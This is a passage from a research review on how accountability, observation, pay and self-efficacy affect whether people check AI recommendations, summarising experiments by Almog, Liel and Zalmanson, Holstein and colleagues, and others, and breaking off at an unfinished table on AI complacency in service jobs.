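If people behave differently after an instruction about responsibility, it is hard to tell whether they want to find errors or to make a good impression. Researchers can study impression management more directly by keeping the task and the advice the same and changing only what an observer will see. Any systematic difference between the groups must then come from that change. Researchers can similarly test whether effort matters by changing what people earn. If people accept wrong advice because checking is not worth the effort, the right payment should change their behaviour even when nobody is watching.

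### AI use reviewed by a stranger or an employer

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people recruited online to classify 50 blurred images. For each image, participants picked one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck, and then saw an AI's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it. Almog told them, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

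Participants earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. At the end, each joined a short video call to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay. The caller was Almog, and participants had no reason to expect to meet him again.

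In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog moved the task to a real workplace. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a $10 job. He would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, guided by scores from a personnel specialist. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of correct final answers. For the rest, she also saw how often they had switched. All the workers knew what she would see and that she had instructions to favour those likely to be most accurate in another session with the same AI.

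The table compares the groups. The figures for visible AI use are the comparison groups' averages plus Almog's estimated effects, and the last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Video call, AI use not reviewed | Video call, AI use reviewed | Freelance job, AI use private | Freelance job, AI use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 46.8% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's answer | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
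| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 14.5 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Seconds spent on the recommendation | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Extra correct answers per 100 switches | 78 | 78 | 78 | 77 |

In both experiments, people whose AI use was visible switched significantly less often and gave significantly fewer correct final answers. None of the differences in time was significant at the usual threshold. The freelancers spent two extra seconds on the first answer, a difference that was close to significant, but those answers were not noticeably more accurate.

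Participants in the video-call experiment gave up only about 14 cents to look better, since their chance of winning $5 fell by 2.7 percentage points. But 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the other 110. The freelancers had more to lose, because the specialist could see their lower accuracy as well as their lower use of the AI.

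The two samples gave such similar results that a fluke is unlikely, although the same researcher ran both experiments and used the same kind of images. In the video-call experiment, the effect seemed to come from participants who were not white, but Almog found no such racial difference among the freelancers.

### Rejecting advice in order to look independent

A person can look independent by rejecting advice without checking it. If being observed had made Almog's participants check the recommendations more closely, they would have dropped mainly the wrong ones, and each remaining switch would have brought a larger gain. The last row of the table shows no such improvement.

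Almog tested this with a simulation that randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by freelancers whose AI use was private. Rejecting recommendations at random had about the same effect on accuracy as being observed. The private group's average gain in accuracy from using the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, compared with a gain of 20.3 points for workers whose use was visible.

Almog's model explains why a worker might do this deliberately. Suppose she wants the highest score from an evaluator who rewards accuracy but penalises reliance on the AI. She should then switch only if

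confidence in her own answer ≤ κ − λ

Here κ is the probability that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty for relying on it, in units of accuracy. With no penalty, a worker who trusts the 85% figure should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. A penalty means she should keep some answers that she knows are probably worse than the AI's.

The workers' fear of a penalty was realistic, at least judging by how they scored one another. Almog asked 93 rehired freelancers to score other workers' results, and based part of their pay on the accuracy of one worker they had scored, usually one they had favoured. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. If workers expected the specialist to score in the same way, λ would be 0.36 and the threshold would fall from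 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who was 60% sure that she saw a dog would then do best to keep that answer, even if the AI labelled it a bear.

To learn what workers thought their AI use would reveal, Almog also let them choose one compliment for their public profile. In the private group, 11.9% chose the statement that they had confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the profile to show whether their AI use was above average. The second group had also read that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which probably strengthened the effect, but the warning did not tell them which quality to emphasise. They seem to have wanted to show that they trusted their own judgement, which is different from having good reason to trust it.

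Some of the freelancers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist had been assured that they had a good record. This made no difference. According to Almog, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

The private group was accountable for its results, whereas the visible group was also judged on one feature of its method. Process accountability might have worked better if the specialist had asked why workers rejected particular recommendations. She saw only a percentage, which any worker could lower without thinking. The recruiter could do the same if her manager receives a monthly report of how often she follows the ranking.

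The desire to impress can also make people follow advice more closely. In the house-valuation experiment, people writing for a loan officer relied more on an algorithm of unknown accuracy than people deciding whether to sell did. An algorithm may look objective to a lender, but an employer choosing staff may see relying on one as timid. In either case, people can change how much they rely on the advice without learning more about whether it is right.

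### Following an algorithm that is plainly wrong

In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (2025), Liel and Zalmanson report four studies of 1,445 crowd-workers, people paid to do small online tasks. The workers classified images, a task simple enough for people to do perfectly without help, yet many followed an AI's wrong recommendations. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), covers three studies of 1,085 workers, in which they followed wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

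Liel and Zalmanson modelled their studies on research into social conformity. The best-known experiments in that field are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s, in which participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing other people give an obviously wrong answer. Many repeated it. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people assume that the others are probably right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to gain acceptance or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing.

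Liel and Zalmanson argue that an algorithm can exert normative pressure because an organisation has given it a legitimate place in the work. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that it partly accounted for the link between the AI's advice and the workers' errors. But this discomfort may not come from social pressure. Someone who suspects the AI noticed something she missed will also feel uneasy about contradicting it. A crowd-worker may also worry that the client will refuse to pay for answers that differ from the algorithm's.

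The main rival explanations are trust in the AI's judgement and a wish to save attention, but neither fits all the findings by itself. Workers followed an AI's wrong recommendations more often than identical ones they believed came from humans. In their first report, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), Liel and Zalmanson also found the AI label more persuasive than a label that attributed the advice to a crowd. Accepting human advice saves just as much attention, so the wish to save it cannot alone explain these differences. Greater trust in AI or the status of algorithms at work could explain them.

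Workers followed fewer wrong recommendations when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. If they had followed the AI only because they believed it knew better, they would have had at least as much reason to follow it when more was at stake. The finding fits better with the idea that workers follow the AI to save effort, because important decisions justify a closer look. It also fits social pressure, since a worker may accept the discomfort of disagreeing in order to prevent harm. But trust and saved effort together could produce the whole pattern without social pressure, if people skip the check mainly when they trust the source.

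Research on other machines gives limited support to the idea of social pressure. The review in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people doing simple perceptual tasks conform less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans, the reverse of what Liel and Zalmanson found with algorithms. It also reports that normative conformity to robots is generally weaker, but can increase when they look or behave more like people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas when given either a human majority's answers or an AI's. The AI appeared able to influence even these judgements, but apparently through a different mechanism from the human majority.

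The explanation matters for accountability because people who defer to the AI to save effort may start checking its advice when they expect questions, while people who feel pressure to agree may defer even more. An experimenter could help separate the explanations by promising some workers that the client will never learn whether they disagreed with the AI. The promise should reduce conformity caused by fear of the client's reaction, but not conformity caused by trust or a wish to save effort.

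### Choosing a system that may need defending

People may also have to justify their choice of an AI system before it gives them any advice. In an experiment reported in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) gave 468 people a choice between three imaginary systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One was fully transparent and 75% accurate, another was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and the third was not transparent but 95% accurate.

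Half the participants read that they alone were responsible for the choice and must be able to justify it. The others read that their choice would only contribute to the final decision and that they would not have to justify it. Both groups read that they should choose conscientiously.

Someone who wants an easily defended choice might prefer the transparent system because she can explain how it works. Hunsicker and colleagues originally predicted that accountability would lead people to prefer it for this reason. They later replaced the prediction with an open question, because participants had to justify only their choice of system and might not have imagined having to explain its later decisions.

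In the main analysis, accountable participants instead had 1.45 times the other group's odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.03). If a third of the unaccountable group had chosen the most accurate system, for example, this ratio would imply about 42% in the accountable group. But the result was no longer significant after excluding people who could not correctly say afterwards whether they had been asked to feel accountable, so Hunsicker and colleagues declined to interpret it.

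This caution is reasonable, although the smaller sample alone could explain why the result was no longer significant. The question about accountability was answered incorrectly by 106 people, so the instruction evidently barely registered with many of them. Accountable participants also did not take noticeably longer to choose.

Even a robust shift towards accuracy would not have shown why participants chose as they did, because "I chose the most accurate system" is at least as easy to say to a manager as "I chose the one we can explain". The choice also had no correct answer, since the instructions presented all three systems as good enough for the market. A clearer test would vary the audience, so that some participants expected to face a statistician and others a patients' representative. If each group chose what its audience would probably prefer, the wish for approval would be a much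 more likely explanation.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, changed the reward instead of the audience. They begin with a model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or make the effort to solve the task. If she wants the best return, she accepts when

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

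Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem herself. If she has an 80% chance of being right on her own, she will accept advice from any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. She may therefore follow an AI that she knows is worse at the task than she is, without trusting it too much or feeling any pressure to agree.

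Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus for people who choose to solve a task themselves and get it right. They tested it on 180 participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose one themselves.

Participants in the baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Those in the static group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. In the dynamic group, a right answer also earned 3 pence, but the bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. In every group, participants could earn at most £1.80 from the images.

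| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI's answer accepted where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI's answer accepted where people were better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
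| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, including on images where people did better than the AI, so Holstein and colleagues conclude that the bonuses reduced overreliance. But acceptance fell much more on images where the AI did better. The baseline group, guided by the AI's stated confidence, was already quite selective. It accepted the AI's answer 51 percentage points more often on images where the AI did better than on images where people did. This gap shrank to 14 points with the static bonus and 39 with the dynamic one.

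The effects on accuracy are also less certain than they look. The dynamic group's overall advantage over the baseline was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5, well short of the roughly 2 needed for significance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, which would ordinarily require thousands of people per group, so their method of weighting the data seems to have overstated the precision of the result. Even the larger gain on images where people were better, 0.25 standard deviations, would probably not pass an ordinary test. The fall in acceptance is still convincing because it was large.

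The static bonus also led some people to choose to solve an image and then enter the answer the AI had just given them. This resembles a token check, because they earned credit for independent work without adding any independent judgement. Some participants said they had chosen to solve images for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI.

The 45.4% figure probably overstates the pretence, since people who honestly solve an easy image will often reach the same answer as the AI. Other results suggest that copying was still common. On images where the AI was better than people, the static group accepted its answer less than a third of the time, yet got 84.1% right, compared with 81.4% in the baseline group. If they had judged the rest themselves, their accuracy should have fallen. Researchers could estimate the copying more precisely by counting how often people who chose to solve an image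 gave the AI's wrong answer, because few would make the same mistake by chance among 16 categories.

Nobody watched these participants, so they had little reason to copy the AI's answer to impress anyone. A reward for appearing to work independently was enough to make them copy it. If office staff receive a bonus for each recommendation they mark as reviewed, similar copying there need not come from embarrassment or a wish to be liked.

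Paying for accuracy can show whether people are able to do better, but not why they did worse before. A large enough reward might persuade a worker to make an effort or, just as easily, to endure the discomfort of contradicting an algorithm. If the reward has no effect, she may be unable to recognise the error. To measure a social motive, researchers have to vary the audience while people are paid for accuracy, as Almog did. Holstein and colleagues varied only the payment, and none of their groups earned more for accuracy alone.

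### Which tests of genuine checking were run

People who are really checking automated advice should focus on doubtful advice, reject what is wrong and keep what is right, and continue checking after others stop watching. The studies tested some of these behaviors more than others.

| Study | Focus on doubtful advice | Wrong advice rejected, right advice kept | Audience removed |
|---|---|---|---|
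| Almog, both experiments | Not tested | Tested, with no improvement when AI use was visible | Separate groups with and without review of AI use |
| Liel and Zalmanson | Not reported | Results reported for wrong advice only | Not reported |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | No advice to check | No wrong choice to reject | Separate groups with and without a need to justify |
| Holstein and colleagues | Tested, but the bonus marked the images | Tested, with less acceptance of both good and bad advice | No audience in any group |

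The dynamic bonus did direct effort towards doubtful advice. Participants accepted the AI's answer on 10.1% of the images that carried a bonus and 45.2% of those that did not. But the researchers had attached the bonus to images on which the AI had low confidence, so participants could tell from the bonus which answers to check. A recruiter, by contrast, has to notice for herself that an applicant's dates do not add up.

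Each person in Almog's experiment worked under one condition throughout, so the private groups don't quite test whether people keep checking after they lose their audience.

None of these studies compares logged checks made in private with logged checks made under observation. Almog's freelance job comes closest, but he recorded only response times and switches. Workers had no evidence to open beyond the blurred image, and two extra seconds on an answer could mean closer inspection or hesitation. The specialist also saw how often workers used the AI, which gave them a reason to use it less. If she had instead seen how often they opened a sharper copy of the image, they might have opened more copies, and Almog would have needed their final answers to tell whether they had looked at those copies.

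## Studies of self-efficacy, self-confidence and self-trust

Accountability may lead some people to check automated advice while hardly affecting others. One possible reason is that people differ in self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a given task. When an audit is announced, a recruiter who is sure she can spot a false reference may telephone former employers, while a colleague who doubts her own ability to do so has less reason to call. Psychologists say that self-efficacy moderates the effect of accountability on checking if the size of that effect varies with self-efficacy.

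Moderation is easy to confuse with prediction, in which people with high self-efficacy check more whether or not they are accountable. The invented figures below illustrate the difference.

| Share of recommendations checked (invented) | Not accountable | Accountable | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: low self-efficacy | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Moderation: high self-efficacy | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
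| Prediction only: low self-efficacy | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Prediction only: high self-efficacy | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

If half the people have low self-efficacy, average checking rises from 25% to 45% in both cases, so averages alone cannot distinguish them. Surveying only people who are accountable would not distinguish them either, because those with high self-efficacy check more in both cases. Researchers have to vary accountability and compare its effects on people with low and high self-efficacy. They also need a large sample, because estimates of a difference between two effects are less precise than estimates of the average effect. With the moderation figures in the table, detecting the moderation would take about four times as many participants as detecting the average increase.

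The same change can have opposite effects on people with different beliefs about themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that sometimes declined to advise. Experiencing this made people who considered themselves expert more likely to accept the advice they did receive, and people who thought they had little expertise less likely to accept it. The experiment found no evidence that abstention changed people's confidence in their own answers. Accountability might also affect different people in opposite ways, but this experiment measured whether people accepted advice, not whether they checked it.

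### Real checks, deference and rejection without checking

The earlier cost example, in which one recommendation in ten was wrong and a check took an effort of 1, shows how moderation could arise. Suppose the user is no longer certain that a check will find an error, but believes it will do so with probability q. She will then check if

0.1 × q × loss from a missed error > 1

A user who puts q at 0.9 will check once the loss exceeds about 11, while one who puts it at 0.4 will check only once it exceeds 25. If an employer raises the loss from 5 to 20, the confident user will start checking but the doubtful one will not. A further increase to 30 will make the doubtful user start checking too, but will not affect the confident user, who is already checking. High self-efficacy can thus make people respond more to an increase in accountability when the pressure is low and less when it is already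 higher.

A user who doubts her own ability and has to justify her decisions can still follow the automated advice to protect herself from blame, or make token checks, since neither takes any skill. Accountability could therefore make her look busier and defer more to the advice.

High self-trust, the willingness to keep one's own judgement when the advice disagrees, may instead lead people to reject advice without checking it. A recruiter who is sure of her own shortlist, for example, can reject the program's candidates without opening their files. Accountability may encourage this if she worries, as Almog's freelancers apparently did, that following the program will make her seem unsure of herself.

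These predictions concern different beliefs. A questionnaire that measures only a recruiter's confidence in her own decisions will not show whether she feels able to check the program's decisions.

### Trust in the machine compared with confidence in oneself

Researchers studying automation have mostly studied how self-confidence affects reliance. A common account, which later researchers trace to Lee and Moray (1994), is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise do the task by hand. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports consistent results from a face-matching task, in which people with a favourable view of an automated aid gained more from using it. But the questions used to measure these views were not specifically about trust, and participants answered them after the task, which may have influenced their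 views.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested the account with 80 students, who judged from the length of bars on a screen whether factory products were faulty. The students first worked alone and rated their confidence, then practised with an alarm system and rated their trust in it. The system was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. In the main trials, half of each group learned after every decision whether it had been correct.

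The table converts the study's scores for telling good products from faulty ones into approximate percentages, assuming no general preference for either answer.

| Products judged correctly | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 90% | 70% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Students with the system, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Students with the system and feedback | 89% | 79% |

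On a five-point scale, students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.48. Their trust in the better system was similar, at 3.35, but trust in the worse one was only 2.53. Students with the worse system still followed it to some extent, and did worse than when they worked alone. They should have ignored it if people simply compare trust with confidence. Students who trusted their system more after training later relied more on its all-clear signals (a correlation of 0.31), but not on its warnings. Their confidence did not correlate significantly with reliance on either type of signal.

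These correlations don't decisively test the account, because students both trusted the better system more and relied on it more, so the system's quality could explain the correlation across the two groups. The account also concerns the gap between each person's trust and self-confidence, whereas Wiczorek and Meyer compared group averages and correlated each rating with behaviour separately. By contrast, Colombatto and colleagues cite research by Chong and colleagues (2022) suggesting that self-confidence may affect reliance more than confidence in the AI does.

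Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students treated the system as a teammate, feeling that they should use the help they were offered but also contribute something themselves. An experiment they cite on human advisers gives this some support, since even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice. Participants in that experiment also took more advice when the task was important, apparently to share responsibility. If accountability makes a decision feel more important, it might have the same effect. Wiczorek and Meyer propose assigning responsibility more clearly but did not test this.

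People may also depend more on an aid without trusting it more. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked online participants whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. How often they kept their own answer instead is a simple measure of self-trust.

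The two groups' switching changed in different directions, broadly following the aid's accuracy, although neither group's trend was significant by itself. Ratings of trust and self-confidence hardly changed. Switching may have changed anyway because participants' confidence varied from image to image. If someone's first answers are right 75% of the time, she has misjudged every image on which she disagrees with an aid that is always right, but only a quarter of those on which she disagrees with an aid that is right half the time. If she is usually less sure of her wrong answers, she will switch more often as the aid improves, even if she never notices the improvement.

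Holland and colleagues analysed only 80 of the 139 people they recruited. They excluded participants whose first answers were too inaccurate, assuming these participants were not engaged. This may have removed people who made little effort on the first answer because they planned to leave the task to the aid.

An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing moderation. People with higher self-confidence changed their trust more as the aid's accuracy changed. Confident people may therefore be more responsive to evidence about a machine, which gives some support to the idea that accountability would lead them to actually check its advice. But this finding does not show how they would respond to an audience.

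### Intending to check

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) addresses more directly whether people who feel able to check also plan to do so. Du surveyed 432 students through a Chinese research platform, using protection motivation theory, which originally explained why people protect their health. The theory holds that people take precautions when they see a threat as serious and likely to affect them, and believe that the precaution works and that they can carry it out.

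Students rated their self-efficacy on statements such as "I am confident that I can verify the accuracy of AIGC" (AI-generated content). With the other factors held constant, students whose self-efficacy was one standard deviation higher scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on motivation to protect themselves. Motivation predicted intention to verify, with a coefficient of 0.52. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.11 standard deviations between self-efficacy and intention.

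Du did not vary accountability, so this result shows prediction, not moderation. Du also looked for combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to verify, and found three. Self-efficacy was central to one, in which students also felt vulnerable to errors, but made no difference in another. The first combination fits the idea that feeling able to check matters most to people who feel exposed, but a student can feel exposed to errors without expecting to answer to anybody.

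The students may also verify less than they said they intended to. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.21 for agreement that they intended to verify and 3.82 for agreement that skipping the check had benefits such as saving time. Someone who wants to seem responsible can use the same questionnaire to claim both the ability and the intention to check. Du recommends that future studies record what students actually verify.

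### Reporting that one has checked

Some studies ask people what they believe they did in past work, rather than what they plan to do. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used such tools at work at least once a week. For each example, participants rated their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also reported whether they had thought critically about the task, and said they had in 555 examples (59%).

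People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the output, were more likely to report it. Confidence in evaluating output is the closest of these measures to self-efficacy for checking, so this supports the view that people who feel able to check do so more often. Participants who explained what had stopped them from thinking critically mentioned lack of time, the limits of their job, and difficulty improving AI responses on unfamiliar subjects. Accountability might stop people from claiming that checking is somebody else's job, but it would not give them the knowledge they lack.

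Critical thinking is much broader than verification. Only 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the output with outside sources, and 23 described checking sources that the AI had cited, so at most 43% described either kind of check. Others described rewriting their prompts or judging whether the output met their own standards. The researchers had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged them to recognise it in their own work.

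The direction of influence is also uncertain. A worker who often finds errors will probably become more confident in evaluating the AI and less confident in the AI itself. Careful workers may also report both more confidence and more checking, and the same problem affects the finding about pilots who felt accountable. Lee and colleagues took account of people's general tendency to reflect on their work but did not measure how accountable anyone was.

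Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, later surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye and did not find such a direct connection. Neither students' opinion of their own thinking ability nor their confidence in working with the AI directly predicted whether they reported critical thinking. Both were associated with more practical experience of AI, which was linked to reported critical thinking only through how students divided the work with the AI and whether they actively reworked its output.

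The two surveys do not necessarily conflict. Confidence in working with an AI may combine confidence in oneself with confidence in the tool, and Lee and colleagues found that these were related to critical thinking in opposite ways. Akgun and Toker also asked students only one yes-or-no question about critical thinking, whereas Lee and colleagues collected several examples from each worker. Neither survey can show whether people found errors.

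### Recorded behaviour and missed information

Researchers can test whether people catch errors by planting one. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. The researchers generated a plan for each event with ChatGPT, removed a key step from it, and let participants use the result as advice. In the instructions, they warned that AI systems can make mistakes and recommended checking important information. They offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

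In the first experiment, 200 participants chose whether to see the advice. Those who asked for it tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as the account based on trust and confidence predicts. People who obtained or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss key information. This resembles an omission error, because nothing in the advice pointed to what was missing. These gaps are better evidence of poor checking than questionnaire answers, although people who asked for help may also have been weaker planners. It is also impossible to tell from a finished plan whether the participant looked for gaps and found none or never looked.

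In a second experiment, researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. A recruiter who rates her own ability after using the program may therefore rate it higher because of the advice, without realising it. If researchers measure self-efficacy only at the end, they cannot tell whether it influenced her use of the advice or resulted from it.

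Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, recorded more of what people did before deciding. They asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could ask to see an AI's answer and then its explanation. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. A questionnaire about how participants usually make decisions measured vigilance, the tendency to gather information thoroughly, and buck-passing, the tendency to leave decisions to others.

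Participants with high buck-passing scores looked at the AI's answer for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with low scores. The relationship fell just short of statistical significance after Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). Among people who opened an explanation, those with higher buck-passing scores answered faster, by 0.4 seconds per point on a 12-point scale, while those with higher vigilance scores answered more slowly, by about 0.5 seconds per point. A typical difference between people on either scale (one standard deviation) corresponds to about 1.2 seconds, compared with an average answering time of 14 seconds. Participants who scored higher on buck-passing also said they relied more on the AI.

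Earlier research that Mei and colleagues cite found that people who pass the buck tend to be less confident in their decisions, though buck-passing is not the same as low self-efficacy. The results modestly support the prediction that such people turn to the machine and examine its advice less closely. But people who rated their nutrition knowledge below average spent about four seconds longer on explanations than those who rated it above average. They may have been more careful or found the text harder to understand.

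Reading the AI's explanation was also a poor way to check its answer. For some of the wrong answers, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for the error, so a conscientious reader could spend more time on misleading arguments. The logs recorded no search for outside evidence.

| Statements judged correctly | Looked at the AI's answer | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

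Part of the large difference on the bottom row may be because people asked for the AI's answer when they were already unsure. Participants with different decision-making styles used the AI differently but did not differ significantly in accuracy. All of them had read the same story about a manager who wanted a pamphlet for a children's health organisation, so the experiment could not show whether accountability affects buck-passers differently.

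### The experiment that would test moderation

Only indirect evidence supports the claim that self-efficacy or self-trust moderates the effect of accountability on checking. No known experiment varies accountability, measures either belief beforehand and logs what people verify, though one may exist. The recruitment experiment *Check the box!* comes closest, because it varied an instruction about responsibility and recorded which pages people opened. The researchers measured conscientiousness and enthusiasm for technology, but not whether participants felt able to detect the program's errors.

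*The extended hollowed mind* proposes experiments that would provide much of the missing evidence. Researchers would vary accountability and record how often people correct planted errors, how much time and effort they put into cross-checking, and how good their sources are. To test whether confidence changes the effect of accountability, researchers would also have to ask people, before showing them any advice, how confident they are that they could find an error. Asking separately how confident they are in making the decision would help to distinguish the two beliefs.

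Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most experiments on accountability and automated advice. Researchers need about 200 people, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. They need about 800 for the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effects on people with low and high self-efficacy.

People with high self-efficacy may also be better at checking. Researchers could measure this skill in a practice task with known errors, then compare people who perform equally well but differ in how capable they feel. If the belief itself matters, those who feel more capable should respond differently to an expected interview.

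Researchers could then use the logs and final decisions to test the rival predictions. People who feel able to check should show the signs of genuine checking described earlier. Those who want protection from blame should accept more advice, including advice that the files contradict. Those whose self-trust leads them to dismiss the machine should reject both right and wrong advice without opening the files.

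## Interviews and surveys about checking AI output at work

In most of the experiments described so far, participants spent a short time on an invented task and faced no lasting consequences for their mistakes. Someone who uses AI at work may deal with the same client for years and lose that client over one bad letter. If clients give people a stronger reason to check than experimenters do, short experiments may underestimate the effect of accountability. Interviews and surveys can cover these longer relationships, but they rely on what people say about their checking, which may differ from what they do.

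### Checking before a client sees the work

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The participants included lawyers, designers, consultants and shop owners. Twelve owned or had founded their business, and 21 dealt directly with clients. All had used a generative AI tool for work at least three times a week over the previous six months.

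Participants said AI quickly gave them a first draft, which they then had to make safe to send. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this "release work", which includes checking facts, finding sources for claims and deciding what not to give the AI. At one Kenyan law firm, for example, a librarian compares legislation with the official Gazette to see whether Parliament has changed it, and a partner tells staff to treat AI as a starting point and then go back to the statutes. The partner described the librarian's check as an established practice, so it may predate the firm's use of AI.

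Elsewhere, people checked AI output alone. A financial consultant cross-checked every response before using it, and several participants looked up facts on Google. Some gave the same prompt to several AI tools and compared the answers. This is a weaker check because similar tools can share the same blind spots, as Abdulhamid and colleagues point out.

Participants often said they checked AI output because of questions outsiders might ask. One sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed correct, they still had to find references "to defend what it has outputted", because the links the AI supplied led to missing pages. Abdulhamid and colleagues conclude that having to defend a claim to outsiders triggers checking, in addition to any general distrust of AI.

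Someone who already believes an answer, and looks for references to defend it rather than for errors, may stop at the first page that supports it. The search can still expose a false claim if it finds no such page, but it resembles the defensive thinking that Tetlock found in people who had already taken a position.

Some of the work before release also helped hide the use of AI. One business adviser reworded drafts until "it will be difficult, if not impossible for people to know". A client who does not know about the AI can complain about a bad report, but has no reason to ask how the adviser checked the AI's claims. In practice, the client holds the adviser accountable for the outcome but hardly at all for the process.

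Participants disagreed about how far AI can make up for a lack of expertise. One had used AI to help write a proposal in an unfamiliar field and believed the contribution far exceeded what many experienced people had managed. Another, who trains staff in the power industry, warned that people who use AI outside their own expertise cannot review its output. A client might notice the errors, but only after receiving them.

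The interviews show how accountability to clients could lead to checking, but they cannot measure the size of that effect because they include no comparison group of people who answer to nobody outside the firm. The financial consultant and the head of a telecoms firm, both in back-office roles, said that AI output needs checking, so direct contact with clients cannot be the only reason. People who had given up on AI because checking took too long would not have qualified for an interview. The interviews date from July to October 2023, when one participant avoided ChatGPT for current information because its data ended in September 2021. Users of newer tools may have different reasons to check.

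### Accountability and complacency in service jobs

*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, tests the link between accountability and checking more directly, in six experiments with 1,370 participants. It studies "AI complacency", the tendency to knowingly neglect checking an AI's output. The participants played service employees in invented companies, so they had no real clients or jobs to lose. Only one experiment, with 160 retail employees, specifically recruited people who worked in the industry concerned.

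In the first experiment, participants worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were correct. One falsely claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. Participants in the high-accountability group read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to their manager and justify their decisions. The others read that they had to do only a basic check and that the posts could go to the client without a manager's review.

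For three of the experiments, Le and Kunz analysed whether participants accepted false content. The table shows the links they found, with the percentages in the last column converted from their coefficients.

| AI output to review | Rise in complacency for each point less of accountability | Rise in the odds of accepting the error for each point more of complacency |
|---|---|---|
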